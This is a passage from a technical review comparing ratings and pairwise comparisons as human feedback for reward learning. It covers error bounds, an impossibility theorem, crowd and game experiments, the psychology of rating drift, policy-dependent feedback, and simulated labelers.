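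Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, make the more basic objection that how often labelers prefer an answer doesn't measure how much better it is. In their example, one improvement to a language model's answer removes an obvious spelling mistake, and another replaces dangerous medical advice with correct advice. Labelers would choose the improved answer nearly 100% of the time in both cases, so the Bradley–Terry model would treat the improvements as equally important. Whitfill and Slocum add that real datasets usually contain only one comparison of any given pair, which isn't enough to show how often labelers would prefer each answer.

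The spelling example convincingly shows that agreement measures how easy a difference is to see, not how important it is. The point about single comparisons is weaker, because a reward model pools many similar pairs and can learn a preference frequency for a type of difference even if no pair is labeled twice. When labelers put a dollar value on the better of two answers, the distribution of those values was more peaked than a logistic curve. This doesn't count against Bradley–Terry, which makes an assumption about the noise in judging a given pair, not about how values are spread over different pairs.

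Ratings indicate a level but don't determine the spacing between true values, because any increasing function of those values would produce the same ratings if the labeler's thresholds were transformed the same way. Repeated ratings can narrow down the spacing indirectly, as comparisons can, because a clip that gets a 2 on some days and a 3 on others must be close to the threshold between them.

### How much noise a comparison has to save

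Ratings are not always better than direct comparisons, even though anyone who has ratings can turn them into comparisons by checking which clip got the higher number. A theorem called the data-processing inequality guarantees that this conversion adds no information, but ratings are only sure to be at least as good if people's direct comparisons are as noisy as the ones derived from their scores. *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (Shah, Parekh and colleagues, 2014) found that direct comparisons were less noisy in most of its crowd experiments.

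So the question becomes how much less noisy comparisons have to be. The 2014 paper considers $d$ items whose true qualities average zero and lie between $-B$ and $B$. A rating is the item's quality plus normally distributed noise with standard deviation $\sigma_c$. A comparison follows the Thurstone model: the labeler perceives the difference between two qualities plus noise with standard deviation $\sigma_o$ and reports only which item seems better. There are $n$ labels, spread evenly over all items or all pairs. The error is the expected squared error per item that the best estimation method makes when the true qualities are as awkward for it as possible. With enough labels, the error for ratings is exactly

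$$E_{\text{rating}} = \frac{d\,\sigma_c^2}{n}$$

and for comparisons it lies between two bounds:

$$0.0008\,\kappa\,\frac{d\,\sigma_o^2}{n} \;\le\; E_{\text{comparison}} \;\le\; \frac{5}{\kappa^2}\,\frac{d\,\sigma_o^2}{n}$$

Here $\kappa$ is the probability of ranking a pair from opposite ends of the quality range correctly times the probability of ranking it incorrectly, so it is at most 1/4.

Both errors grow in proportion to $d/n$, so twice as many clips need twice as many labels in either format, even though the number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of clips. Once there are enough labels for the theorem to apply, the choice between formats depends only on the noise per label and the range of clip qualities.

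The bounds are too loose to guide that choice, though. If $B$ equals $\sigma_o$, then $\kappa$ is 0.022, and the upper bound is more than 500 million times the lower one. The theorem then guarantees that comparisons are better only if the standard deviation of the noise in ratings is at least 100 times that of the noise in comparisons, and that ratings are better only if it is less than about 1/240 as large. Every realistic case falls between these two thresholds. Even with $\kappa$ at its maximum of 1/4, the bounds differ by a factor of 400,000. The 2015 paper extends the result to a wider family of comparison models, including Bradley–Terry, but leaves the exact boundary to future work.

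When there are many clips of similar quality, a standard large-sample calculation puts the error for comparisons at about $0.79\,d\sigma_o^2/n$, so comparisons are better if $\sigma_o^2$ is less than 1.27 times $\sigma_c^2$. If labelers compare two clips by silently rating both and picking the higher one, the noise from both ratings adds up, so $\sigma_o^2$ is $2\sigma_c^2$ and comparisons need 57% more labels for the same accuracy. Comparisons are better only if seeing the clips side by side removes more than 36% of that combined variance. At the speeds White and colleagues recorded, 14 ratings a minute against 9 comparisons, it has to remove about 59% for comparisons to match ratings in the same labeling time.

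A labeler who sees two clips together can ignore everything they have in common, including the labeler's own mood and standards that day. However, comparisons of very unequal clips are less useful for measuring the size of the gap between them. When two clips differ by twice $\sigma_o$, labelers nearly always give the same answer, which provides about a fifth as much information about the gap as a comparison of two nearly equal clips.

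### Which pairs to compare

These results assume that labelers compare every pair equally often. In the 2015 paper, Shah and colleagues also analyze unequal comparisons, treating items as points and drawing a line between any two that a labeler compares. If the lines form a chain, so that each item is compared only with its neighbors, small errors accumulate along it. The total squared error then grows at least as fast as $d^3/n$, instead of $d^2/n$ for the complete set of pairs. The same holds for two densely connected clusters joined by a single line.

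With 100 clips of similar quality, a chain needs about 34 times as many comparisons as an even spread over all pairs for the same precision. Comparing every clip with one fixed reference clip needs about twice as many as the even spread. A reinforcement learning system that always pairs clips from the same stage of training ends up with something close to a chain or a set of clusters. Mixing old clips with new ones, or continuing to use a reference clip, avoids this. Ratings don't need such links between clips as long as the scale doesn't shift.

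All these theorems treat every clip as a separate unknown. A reward model has to predict the value of unlabeled clips from what they have in common with labeled ones, so $d$ is closer to the number of relevant features than to the number of clips. The theorems also assume that ratings are right on average, so they don't cover distorted scales.

### When the rating scale is bent

*Provable Benefits of Policy Learning from Human Preferences in Contextual Bandit Problems* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2023) includes the distortion in its analysis. A contextual bandit is a reinforcement-learning problem with a single step, in which the agent sees a situation, picks an action and collects a reward. The agent in this analysis can't experiment and must use a fixed set of $n$ labels to choose a policy. The error is how much less reward that policy earns on average than the best policy.

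Earlier models of ratings added a constant bias to each item's true reward. Such a bias can make a worse action look better forever, and then no amount of data helps. Ji and colleagues think that this is too pessimistic about people. In their model a rating is

$$\tilde r = h(r, \epsilon)$$

where $r$ is the true reward, $\epsilon$ is normally distributed noise with variance $\sigma^2$, and $h$ is a function that the learner doesn't know. The average rating $\bar h(r)$ must rise whenever $r$ rises. The labeler can bend the scale but still gets the order right on average. There are also technical conditions, such as that the noise is symmetric and that $\bar h(0) = 0$.

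Their main example has rewards between 0 and 1 and

$$h(r,\epsilon) = r^2 + r^2\,\epsilon|\epsilon|, \qquad \bar h(r) = r^2$$

They describe squaring the reward as modeling a labeler with strong tastes, who rates poor items even lower and good items even higher. But on a scale from 0 to 1, squaring lowers every reward between the two ends, including those of good items. It shrinks differences at the bottom, where rewards of 0.1 and 0.2 become ratings of 0.01 and 0.04, and stretches them at the top, where 0.8 and 0.9 become 0.64 and 0.81.

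The squeezed end is the problem. Averaging $n$ ratings pins down the average rating to within roughly $1/\sqrt n$. With 10,000 ratings that is about 0.01, but a rating of 0.01 corresponds to a true reward of 0.1, so the learner can't reliably tell an action worth 0.1 from a worthless one. In general, undoing the square means taking the square root of $1/\sqrt n$, which gives $n^{-1/4}$. Ji and colleagues accordingly derive an error of at least

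$$\frac{c\,\sigma}{n^{1/4}}$$

for some constant $c$, even when the data cover every action equally. For comparisons that follow the Bradley–Terry model without any bias, they show that the error falls at least as fast as $n^{-1/2}$. Reducing the error to a tenth would take 100 times as many comparisons but 10,000 times as many ratings.

The contrast is less sharp than it looks, because the slow rate is a worst case that arises when all the good actions have rewards near zero, where squaring compresses differences. If the choice is between rewards of 0.5 and 0.6, the ratings differ by 0.11 on average and the distortion does no harm. The example is also a poor illustration of the slow rate, because its noise shrinks along with $r^2$. Ratings near zero are therefore almost free of noise, and if a learner picks whichever of two actions has the higher average rating, its error still falls as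 $n^{-1/2}$. The slow rate does appear if the noise stays the same size everywhere, as in $r^2 + \epsilon$. It is then unavoidable, since recalibrating the scale afterwards can't recover differences already lost in the noise.

The guarantee for comparisons is also weak, because it contains a constant that grows exponentially with the square root of the number of situation–action pairs. With 100 such pairs and rewards of at most 1, the constant is about 22,000, so the bound is informative only with a very large number of labels. Comparisons may perform much better in practice, but the theorem wouldn't explain why.

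Ji and colleagues also study an algorithm for data in which some actions are rarely rated. It subtracts a safety margin from the average rating of those actions. They prove that when the variance of the noise is known but its distribution is not, the algorithm can lose a constant share of the reward however large the number of labels $n$ is, because a single extreme rating can make a bad action rank highest. Their proof uses a problem with $n^2$ actions, nearly all of which have one rating or none. Because the number of actions grows faster than the number of labels, the result doesn't show that ratings fail in a fixed problem as more are collected.

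#### When comparisons are just as biased

The first comparison was unequal by design, since the ratings were biased and the comparisons were not. Ji and colleagues therefore repeat it with a labeler who compares the distorted values:

$$P(a_2 \succ a_1) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\bar h(r(a_2)) - \bar h(r(a_1)))}}$$

They take a single situation with two actions, whose distorted values lie between 0 and 1, and ask how many labels it takes to find the better action with a given level of confidence. The result is

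$$\frac{n_{\text{rating}}}{n_{\text{comparison}}} < 0.25\,\sigma^2$$

where $\sigma^2$ now measures ordinary noise added to each rating. Ratings need fewer labels whenever $\sigma$ is 2 or less, and since the whole scale is only 1 wide, that covers almost any labeler who is paying attention.

The constant of 0.25 is doubtful because it comes from dividing two bounds that are not equally tight. A direct calculation gives a ratio near $\sigma^2$. Ratings would then need fewer labels than comparisons when the standard deviation of their noise is less than the width of the scale, instead of twice the width. Most labelers still meet this condition. With a standard deviation of a quarter of the scale, one rating would be worth about 16 comparisons.

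The bigger problem is that the two formats have equal bias but very unequal noise. Under the formula above, the labeler picks the better action only 73% of the time, even when choosing between the best possible action and the worst. A person who compared clips by silently rating both would be that unreliable only if the noise in each rating had a standard deviation of about 1.1, which is more than the entire scale. At that level of noise, the advantage of ratings disappears. The reversal therefore depends heavily on the noise assumed for each format, and it is no better evidence for ratings than the first result was for comparisons.

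Ji and colleagues similarly argue that, because comparisons have no built-in advantage, their practical success makes it reasonable to believe that people compare with less bias and noise than they rate. This inference is sensible, but it relies on practical results, and one would still have to measure the noise in both formats to confirm it.

Two limits of the setting matter for reinforcement learning. First, the learner averages raw ratings and uses them directly as rewards, so the results don't cover methods that fit rating classes or use only the ratings' order. Second, the problem has only one step, so it doesn't show the worst effect of a distorted rating scale, which is to make a worse course of action look better. If the agent takes only one action, any increasing distortion leaves the best action ranked first, but over two steps it may not. For example, rewards of 0.6 and 0.6 have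 a higher total than rewards of 1 and 0 (1.2 versus 1), but squaring each reward reverses the order (0.72 versus 1). An agent trained on the squared rewards would choose the worse course even with unlimited data, and so would an agent trained on comparisons from a labeler who followed the squared values.

### Better most of the time or better on average

Misjudging the distances between returns also does harm when outcomes depend on chance. Suppose a steady policy earns a return of 5 in every run, while a risky one earns 6 in 60% of its runs and 0 in the rest. The steady policy averages 5 and the risky one 3.6, but if a labeler compares one run of each, the risky run is better 60% of the time. This is the basis for the claim that comparisons favor policies with a high median over policies with a high average.

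A reward model gives a value to each run, and the agent maximizes the average of those values, so the result depends on the values the model has learned for returns of 0, 5 and 6. The claim would be right if the system instead counted which policy won more often. The table shows four possible sets of learned values, with the lowest value set to 0 in each. In the first two, labelers compare all pairs of returns equally often.

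| Labels | Fitted values of 0, 5 and 6 | Steady policy | Risky policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons with Bradley–Terry errors | 0, 5, 6 | 5 | 3.6 |
| Comparisons with 10% errors on every pair | 0, 1.6, 3.3 | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| Ratings "bad", "neutral", "good" | 0, 1, 2 | 1 | 1.2 |
| Ratings "bad", "good", "good" | 0, 2, 2 | 2 | 1.2 |

With Bradley–Terry errors, labelers disagree more about 5 and 6 than about 0 and 5, so the model recovers the true gaps and picks the steady policy. It would still pick that policy with inexact estimates, as long as the estimated gap between 0 and 5 was at least 1.5 times the estimated gap between 5 and 6. In the second row, the labeler is wrong equally often on every pair, so the two estimated gaps are equal and the agent chooses the gamble.

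Ratings can fail in the same way. In the third row, the labeler uses three classes, the program treats them as equally spaced, and the agent again prefers the gamble. In the fourth row, the labeler groups 5 and 6 together, and the agent chooses correctly, largely by luck. With ratings as with comparisons, the error comes from treating unequal steps as equal.

Counting wins favors the policy more likely to earn more when one run of each is compared, which isn't always the policy with the higher median or the higher average. Suppose one policy earns 4 in 55% of its runs and 0 otherwise, and another earns 3 in 55% of its runs and 5 otherwise. The first has the higher median, 4 against 3, but the second wins about 70% of comparisons.

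### An impossibility theorem and a way around it

Whitfill and Slocum formalize the spacing problem as a theorem about language models. In their example, model A corrects a critical error in a medical answer, an improvement worth 100 points, while model B gives slightly better answers to two other prompts, worth 0.2 points each. B wins two of the three comparisons, although A is far more useful.

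No algorithm that sees only comparisons between answers to the same prompt can always pick the model that the developer prefers. The proof uses two models, the first better on one prompt and the second better on another, and two developers who agree about which answer is better on each prompt but disagree about which prompt matters more. Both developers would give the same comparisons, so any algorithm would choose the same model for both, and one of them would get the wrong model.

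The theorem assumes that labelers answer without noise. If they answered with Bradley–Terry errors, the two developers would differ in how consistently they made each choice, and an algorithm could tell them apart. How much the theorem matters in practice therefore depends on whether people make fewer errors when a difference matters more. They probably don't when the differences are obvious, whether those differences are trivial, as in the spelling example, or dangerous.

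The theorem isn't an argument for ordinary rating scales either. Whitfill and Slocum also reject those, because a score of 1 out of 5 isn't one-fifth as good as a score of 5. They ask labelers how much they would pay to replace one answer with a better one, which still compares a pair but also measures the size of the difference. If the stated amounts are accurate and cover every pair, training on them finds the preferred model. However, the labelers didn't actually pay. The paper also divides each person's amounts by their standard deviation to put everyone on one scale, which can erase real differences, just as standardizing ratings can.

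One of the paper's experiments suggests how often the theorem matters in practice. It used pairs of models that differed on only three prompts, so that labelers could judge each prompt and also say which model they preferred overall. A method trained on the comparisons leaned toward the preferred model in 83% of 401 cases, and one trained on the dollar amounts did so in 90%. The methods disagreed in 48 cases, and in those the dollar amounts led to the right choice 92% of the time and the comparisons 33%. With three prompts, the order of the answers was usually enough to identify the preferred model. A real model has to make trade-offs over thousands of prompts, and the experiment can't show whether the errors would cancel out or add up.

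Trajectory comparisons can avoid the theorem's limit, because its proof requires labelers to judge each prompt separately and never weigh one against another. A clip of an agent can contain several kinds of behavior. Suppose a labeler prefers two seconds of steady trotting to one second of sprinting followed by one second lying on the ground. If the labeler adds up the value of each second, as the reward model assumes, then the step from lying down to trotting must be larger than the step from trotting to sprinting. One noiseless comparison therefore gives information about the relative size of the two steps, and clips with other mixtures would narrow their ratio further. However, people may not add up a clip in this way. Clips of one or two seconds also rarely contain such a mixture, and longer ones take more of the labeler's time.

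## Laboratory and crowd experiments on scoring and comparing

In 2014, Shah and colleagues supplemented their theorems with seven experiments measuring how much less noisy comparisons are than ratings. They ran each experiment with 100 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, and paid each worker 20 cents. They randomly assigned each worker to one of two versions. In the scoring version, the worker typed a number for every item, and in the comparing version, the worker saw the items in pairs and picked the one with the larger number.

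| What workers judged | Mistakes when comparing | Mistakes when scoring | Median time comparing | Median time scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Area of a circle, as a share of its box | 6% | 18% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Age of a person in a photograph | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Distance between two American cities | 17% | 46% | 84 s | 305 s |
| Frequency of a piano note | 20% | 31% | 66 s | 134 s |
| Relevance of an image to the search "Internet" | 22% | 27% | 105 s | 185 s |
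| Quality of an advertising tagline | 29% | 31% | 251 s | 342 s |
| Number of spelling mistakes in a paragraph | 40% | 46% | 144 s | 525 s |

To count mistakes the same way for both groups, Shah and colleagues converted the typed numbers into comparisons by checking which of two consecutive items had the higher number. Equal numbers counted as half a mistake. Taglines and image relevance have no correct answer, so the figures for those tasks give the share of answers that disagreed with one another.

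The scoring group did worse in all seven tasks. People evidently don't compare two circles by first estimating both areas. Their scores imply a set of comparisons, but these are worse than the comparisons people make when asked directly, so scores aren't necessarily at least as good as comparisons just because they contain them.

A consistently distorted scale can't explain the extra mistakes, because it keeps the items in the same order. Ratings put items in the wrong order only if the worker's error changes from one item to the next.

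By a rough calculation, comparing circles directly would remove about 65% of the variance in this changing error. The calculation assumes that all pairs of circles differed by the same amount and that the noise followed a normal curve. Under those assumptions, 18% mistakes would put the difference at 0.92 standard deviations of the noise, and 6% would put it at 1.55. The same calculation also gives 65% for the piano notes, but only 28% for the ages. Under the simple model in the previous section, comparisons are more accurate per label only if they remove more than 36%, so they would be the better choice for circles and piano notes, while scores would be better for ages.

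With about 50 people per version, the table's gaps of 2 points for taglines and 4 points for ages could be chance. The gap for distances is suspiciously large. Workers who typed distances did barely better than guessing, which gives 50% mistakes, although others from the same pool picked the longer of two distances 83% of the time. Perhaps many of those who typed distances were careless. If so, the experiment measured effort as well as judgment, which is still relevant to anyone who pays for labels.

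The comparing group also finished sooner in every task, but the paper doesn't state how many pairs each worker saw, so the time per comparison is uncertain. If each item appeared in only one pair, ten photographs made five comparisons. Comparing two ages then took 6.2 seconds and typing an age took 7, but a comparison took longer than a typed number for circles, images and taglines. If workers instead compared each item with the next, ten photographs made nine comparisons, and comparing was faster per answer in all seven tasks. Workers probably saved some of the time in the spelling task by skimming, because they could find the worse of two paragraphs without counting the mistakes in either.

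Shah and colleagues also tested how well answers from a few people recover the true values. For three of the tasks, they repeatedly drew five workers at random from each group, estimated the values from their answers, and rescaled the estimates to run from −1 to 1. For distances, the average squared error was 0.168 with comparisons and 0.330 with scores. It was 0.444 and 0.508 for piano notes, and 0.358 and 0.350 for spelling, but these last two differences are small compared with the variation between draws. Comparisons gave a more accurate order in all three tasks. For distances, estimates from comparisons put about 77% of pairs in the correct order, compared with 54% for estimates from scores.

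Workers in all of these tasks typed ages, distances, frequencies or a relevance from 0 to 100 rather than using a short rating scale. This takes far more precision than sorting clips of a simulated cheetah into "bad", "neutral" and "good". A labeler with three classes will give many pairs the same rating but should put few of them in the wrong order. So although the experiments are good evidence that people compare quantities better than they estimate them, the evidence is much weaker that people compare clips better than they classify them.

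### Rating a game and choosing the better one

Experiments that use short scales and ask for personal impressions are closer to the labeler's job. In *Rating vs. Preference*, Yannakakis and Hallam (2011) had the same people both rate and compare computer games. In the first of two studies, 76 children aged 8 to 10 played 90-second versions of a game on interactive floor tiles. They rated how fun each version was on a picture of a thermometer, from 0 to 10 in steps of 0.5. After every two versions, they also said which had been more fun.

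The two kinds of answer mostly agreed. Leaving out the pairs that a child had rated equally, the correlation was 0.857, which works out to a match in 93% of cases. (The paper also puts the mismatches at 16.6%, which doesn't fit that correlation.)

The children played each pair in both orders, so the researchers could see whether an answer depended on the order. A child who found the second game more fun both times, for example, had changed their mind. Such reversals made up 48% of the clear cases with ratings, hardly better than the 50% that random answers would produce, and 34% with comparisons. The reversals in the ratings also significantly favored the second game, while those in the comparisons did not.

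The evidence for comparisons is weaker than it looks because the rating result rests on very few cases. The published fractions fit a sample of 21, in which nine children rated the second game higher both times and one rated the first higher both times. Yannakakis and Hallam tested each format against chance but did not test the formats against each other, and in samples this small the difference between 48% and 34% could be due to chance.

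Unlike the first study, the second found ratings slightly more consistent than comparisons. Thirty-six adults played versions of a maze game that differed only in how the camera followed the ball. They rated seven feelings, such as fun, challenge and anxiety, on a five-point scale and then compared the versions. Overall, answers reversed in 31% of clear ratings and 35% of clear comparisons. Comparisons reversed less often than ratings for boredom (11% against 33%) but more often for anxiety (44% against 20%). The order of play significantly affected ratings of fun, challenge, boredom and relaxation but none of the comparisons. When all seven feelings were combined, order had no significant effect on either format.

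The design handicapped each format in some way. People answered the rating questions first and twice as often, and they had to remember two games to compare them. But they had already rated both games by then, so a wish to be consistent may have improved the comparisons. Yannakakis and Hallam conclude that comparisons are the better instrument, and mention a preliminary recalculation, with ties included, in which only the comparisons were significantly consistent. Their main results support the narrower claim that ratings are more sensitive to order.

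### Agreement about emotions in video

Yannakakis and Martínez (2015), in *Grounding Truth via Ordinal Annotation*, looked at agreement between labelers instead. Four researchers watched five short videos and labeled the emotions of the person in each, using two tools. With FeelTrace, they continuously moved a dot to show how pleasant and how active the emotion was. With AffectRank, they clicked only when they saw a change, such as "more pleasant". They therefore made relative judgments with AffectRank, although they compared a moment with the one before it rather than one clip with another.

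Yannakakis and Martínez measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. For pleasantness, alpha reached up to 0.41 with AffectRank, clearly higher than with FeelTrace. Part of the gain came from having eight buttons instead of a continuous plane. When they treated the buttons as eight unordered categories, alpha for pleasantness fell to between 0.27 and 0.29 but was still higher than with FeelTrace. They report no such fall for how active the emotion was.

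The choice of statistic matters even more. The FeelTrace ratings of pleasantness agreed very well by Cronbach's alpha, an older measure, with values up to 0.90. For four labelers, an alpha of 0.90 corresponds to an average correlation of roughly 0.7 between pairs. A constant difference in level between labelers doesn't affect Cronbach's alpha, but it lowers Krippendorff's, at least when the ratings are treated as numbers. The four labelers apparently saw the same rises and falls but put them at different heights on the scale, a form of scale drift. Correcting each person's level might have removed much of AffectRank's advantage.

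In *Ratings are Overrated!* (2015), a review without new data, the same two researchers argue against ratings in general. They consider averaging ratings fundamentally flawed because people use scales differently and the steps on a scale may be unequal. Norman had earlier defended ratings by showing that, in one dataset, a correlation treating them as numbers gave much the same result as one using only their order. The researchers reasonably reply that this supports a method of analysis but doesn't show that ratings are sound to begin with. However, their own evidence is weaker than they suggest. They cite the 2011 game studies as showing more inconsistency in ratings, but the overall figures for the adults show slightly less.

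They accept ratings when a person can see only one version of something, as long as the analysis uses only the order within each person's answers. O'Neill, Delany and Mac Namee (2017), in *Rating by Ranking*, found that labelers agreed more when the analysis treated their ratings as rankings. If people already agree on the order, ratings can provide some of the benefit of comparisons without anyone being asked to compare. Yannakakis, Cowie and Busso (2021), in *The Ordinal Nature of Emotions*, go further and argue that relative judgments suit the way people represent emotions.

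### Why the meaning of a rating shifts

To rate an item, a person places it on a scale kept in memory. Psychologists study this ability with absolute identification tasks, in which a participant hears, for example, one of ten tones that differ only in loudness and has to name its position in the set. In 1956 George Miller pointed out that people do this badly, even though they easily tell the same tones apart in pairs.

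Stewart, Brown and Chater (2005), in *Absolute Identification by Relative Judgment*, collect measured limits on absolute identification. The limit is about 2.3 bits for the frequency of a tone, equivalent to naming five tones without error. It is 1.7 bits for saltiness, or about three levels, and a little over 3 bits for hue. Adding more tones doesn't raise the limit, and spacing them further apart stops helping once people can tell neighboring tones apart.

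The most direct contrast with comparison comes from an experiment that Lacouture and Marley published in 1995. People told two neighboring stimuli apart almost perfectly when those two made up the whole set, but named them correctly much less often when they were part of a larger set. If the quality of a clip were as simple as a pitch, a rating scale with more than about five classes would add little except noise. Clips differ in several ways at once, which should help, so five is not a firm ceiling. Still, this limit may be one reason why White and colleagues got worse results when their scale was too long.

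The preceding item also affects a rating. In a 1970 experiment by Ward and Lockhead, people identified the loudness of tones and learned the correct answer after each one. They still judged tones too loud after a loud tone and too soft after a soft one. In a similar 1971 experiment with lines, Ward and Lockhead found that the effect was stronger when the lines were dimmer and briefer. If clips work the same way, a mediocre run gets too high a rating right after an excellent one, especially if the clip is short and hard to follow.

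In the 1970 experiment, tones from further back had the opposite effect. A loud tone a few trials earlier made people judge the current one softer than it was, as if recent tones had raised their standard for "loud". This effect was weaker and disappeared as more trials passed, so it can explain a standard that shifts from minute to minute, but probably not one that rises over half an hour of training.

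Stewart and colleagues say they know of no absolute identification experiment without strong effects of this kind. In *Sequence Effects in Categorization of Simple Perceptual Stimuli*, the same three researchers also found strong effects when people sorted stimuli into categories, a task closer to choosing between "neutral" and "good".

Their explanation is that people judge how far the current item is from the previous one and add that difference to the previous correct answer, without using any lasting scale. In experiments that support this account, people confused neighboring tones less when each tone was close to the one before.

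Other psychologists dispute this account. Brown, Marley and Lacouture objected in 2007 that people also become more accurate after large jumps, which the model failed to predict. Stewart replied in *Absolute Identification Is Relative* that the model does predict this if researchers estimate its parameters from individual trials, although it understates the effect. *Relative judgement is relatively difficult* reports two later experiments as evidence against the account.

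The dispute matters for long labeling sessions. If people do rate each item relative to the last one, learning the correct answer after each trial keeps their scale from drifting. Labelers in reinforcement learning get no such feedback, so an error in one rating would carry over to the next, and their scale could drift. An occasional reference clip with a fixed rating would give them a stable point of comparison.

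### Where comparisons go wrong

Comparisons have faults of their own. A labeler may prefer clip A to B, B to C, and C to A. No reward function can agree with all three answers, because the returns would have to go around in a circle. Careless mistakes alone produce such cycles. If a labeler picks the wrong clip with probability $p$ on every pair, three comparisons among three clips form a cycle with probability

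$$p(1-p)$$

At the 6% error rate for circles, about one in 18 sets of three forms a cycle. At the 40% error rate for spelling mistakes, nearly one in four does, which is about what random answers would give. Ratings never form a cycle, because numbers always have an order, but this only hides the labeler's mistakes.

A perfectly careful labeler who weighs several qualities can also produce cycles. Suppose three clips of the cheetah rank as follows on three qualities, and the labeler always picks the clip that is better on two of them.

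| Quality | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | A | B | C |
| Posture | B | C | A |
| Smoothness | C | A | B |

Suppose a labeler compares clips two at a time and prefers whichever is better on more qualities. Clip A beats B on speed and smoothness, B beats C on speed and posture, and C beats A on posture and smoothness. Repeating the comparisons produces the same cycle. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to them gives all three clips the same value, so more labels for these pairs don't help. Asking for an overall rating would at least force the labeler to decide how much each quality counts.

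Position can also affect a comparison. In both studies by Yannakakis and Hallam, direct comparisons leaned slightly, but not significantly, toward the second game. The adults' comparisons of fun reversed in 45% of clear cases, close to the rate for random answers. Those games were played one after the other, and clips shown side by side may produce a different bias. Randomizing the positions keeps a labeler who favors one side from consistently favoring one clip, but the affected answers are still noise. Repeating some pairs with the sides swapped shows how common such answers are.

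Both problems are worst when two clips are nearly equal. The children rated the two games equally in 35 of 105 pairs, even though their thermometer had 20 steps, and they still had to say which game was more fun. Those forced answers may reflect real preferences too small to show on the thermometer, or they may be guesses. Yannakakis and Hallam left these pairs out when they calculated agreement, so their figure doesn't show which. Allowing ties avoids forced guesses, but each labeler then needs a personal threshold for "equal", and that threshold can drift like any other point on a scale.

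### When the agent improves

In agent training, the labeler's standard can move because the labeler is watching a learner, a reason that hardly arises with circles or piano notes. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) tested whether people judge the same action differently depending on earlier behavior. They asked Mechanical Turk workers to train a virtual dog to reach a yellow square quickly without crossing green ones. Workers responded to every step with a slider from −50 (punishments such as scolding and a mild electric shock) to 50 (rewards such as praise and treats).

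The researchers told each worker that the dog was already "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task, and the dog then behaved that way for two rounds. A bad dog walked straight through the green squares, an alright dog avoided them by a detour, and a good dog took the shortest permitted route. In the last round every dog took the detour. The table shows how workers responded to the first step of that detour.

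| Behavior in the first two rounds | Median response | Mean response |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | 24 | 9.8 |
| Alright | −23.5 | −18.3 |
| Good | −18 | −10.8 |

Workers tended to reward the step if the dog had behaved badly earlier and to punish it otherwise. Fatigue could explain why people in earlier studies gave less feedback as training went on, but it can't easily explain a change from reward to punishment within three short rounds.

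MacGlashan and colleagues model such feedback with the advantage function, which measures how much better an action is than the agent's usual behavior:

$$A^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s)$$

Here $\pi$ is the agent's current policy, $V^\pi(s)$ is its expected return from state $s$, and $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is its expected return from $s$ if it first takes action $a$. Suppose, to simplify, that the bad route is worth 0, the detour 6 and the best route 10. The detour then earns +6 from a dog trainer used to the bad route, 0 from one used to the detour, and −4 from one used to the best route.

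The experiment only partly fits this pattern. The model predicts a neutral response to a dog that repeats the detour, but people clearly punished it, at least as harshly as they punished a dog that had got worse. They seem to have compared the step with what they wanted as well as with what the dog had done before. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019), which extends the method to neural networks, describes feedback as a judgment relative to the trainer's desired policy. A fixed goal alone can't explain the results either, since the goal was the same for all three dogs.

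The size of the effect may not carry over to ratings of clips. Using treats and shocks encourages people to think about what will teach the dog, and a trainer may sensibly reward a mediocre step to encourage progress. Someone rating a clip without considering how the rating will affect the agent might apply a more consistent standard. The researchers had also told workers how well the dog performed, which made its past performance hard to ignore.

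When a program treats such feedback as a fixed measure of quality, rewarding a correct action can make it less likely to repeat that action. MacGlashan and colleagues demonstrated this with a small wheeled robot. They used TAMER, Knox and Stone's method, to teach the robot to stay still whenever it saw a ball and to drive forward when it saw only a cylinder. The trainer, one of the researchers, taught it to stay with many quick rewards. Later, when the robot saw both objects and correctly stayed, the trainer gave it a single reward, and it then drove forward. TAMER had learned to predict a large reward for staying, so the small one lowered its estimate for staying below its estimate for driving forward.

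The COACH method uses each response from the trainer to make an action more or less likely, so even a small reward strengthens that action. A robot learned five behaviors this way in under two minutes each, but it had only one trainer, who was very well informed.

A reward model fitted to ratings faces the same problem as TAMER. If the same step is rated 24 early in training and −23.5 later, a squared-error fit predicts a rating near zero. Each of these ratings is partly a comparison with the agent's earlier behavior, but the reward model doesn't take that behavior as input.

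A labeler's comparison of two clips can stay the same when their standards rise, but it may change when they start looking for different qualities. MacGlashan and colleagues did not test this. Early on, a labeler may prefer a cheetah that stays upright to one that lunges forward and falls. Once the cheetah stays upright in every run, the labeler may care mostly about speed and could then reverse their preference between the same two clips.

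## Experiments with simulated labelers

A simulated labeler is a program that labels clips using a known reward function. To compare two clips, the program adds up the true reward in each and picks the one with the higher total. To rate a clip, it checks which of several ranges the total falls into. The learning algorithm receives only these labels. Researchers can then score the trained agent with the true reward, which they can't do for tasks without a known reward function.

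Researchers simulate labelers mainly to save time. Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, used 10,000 clips for each of ten tasks and generated five such datasets per task. At 14 ratings a minute, the speed that White and colleagues measured, a person would need about 12 hours to rate one dataset and 600 hours to rate all fifty. Simulation also lets researchers repeat an experiment with different random starts, which matters because two runs of the same method can end very differently. However, Kharyal and colleagues cite a review of preference-based reinforcement learning from 2012 to 2024, which found that researchers had tested fewer than half of the proposed algorithms on people other than themselves.

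### Exact scores against comparisons

In 2017, Christiano and colleagues tested scores without labeling error by using squared error to fit a reward model to the exact total reward of each clip. They compared this with the standard version of their method, which learned from simulated comparisons. After 1,400 comparisons, agents trained with the standard version did slightly better on eight simulated robotics tasks than agents trained on the true reward. The researchers suspected that the learned reward was easier to learn from because it also gave credit to behavior that usually comes before a high reward.

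Comparisons worked much better than exact scores on the robotics tasks, where the size of the rewards varied a lot. That variation may explain the gap, and the Atari results are consistent with this. The researchers clipped the Atari rewards, so the model effectively had to predict only their sign. The two formats still gave significantly different results, but neither was consistently better. Clipping wasn't an option for the robotics tasks, because learning those tasks depends on the relative size of the rewards.

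Exact scores contain all the information in error-free comparisons and more, so the poor robotics results came from the squared-error loss, not the labels. The experiment is therefore evidence against only that way of learning from scores, and later researchers who returned to ratings mostly changed the loss.

### When more rating classes help

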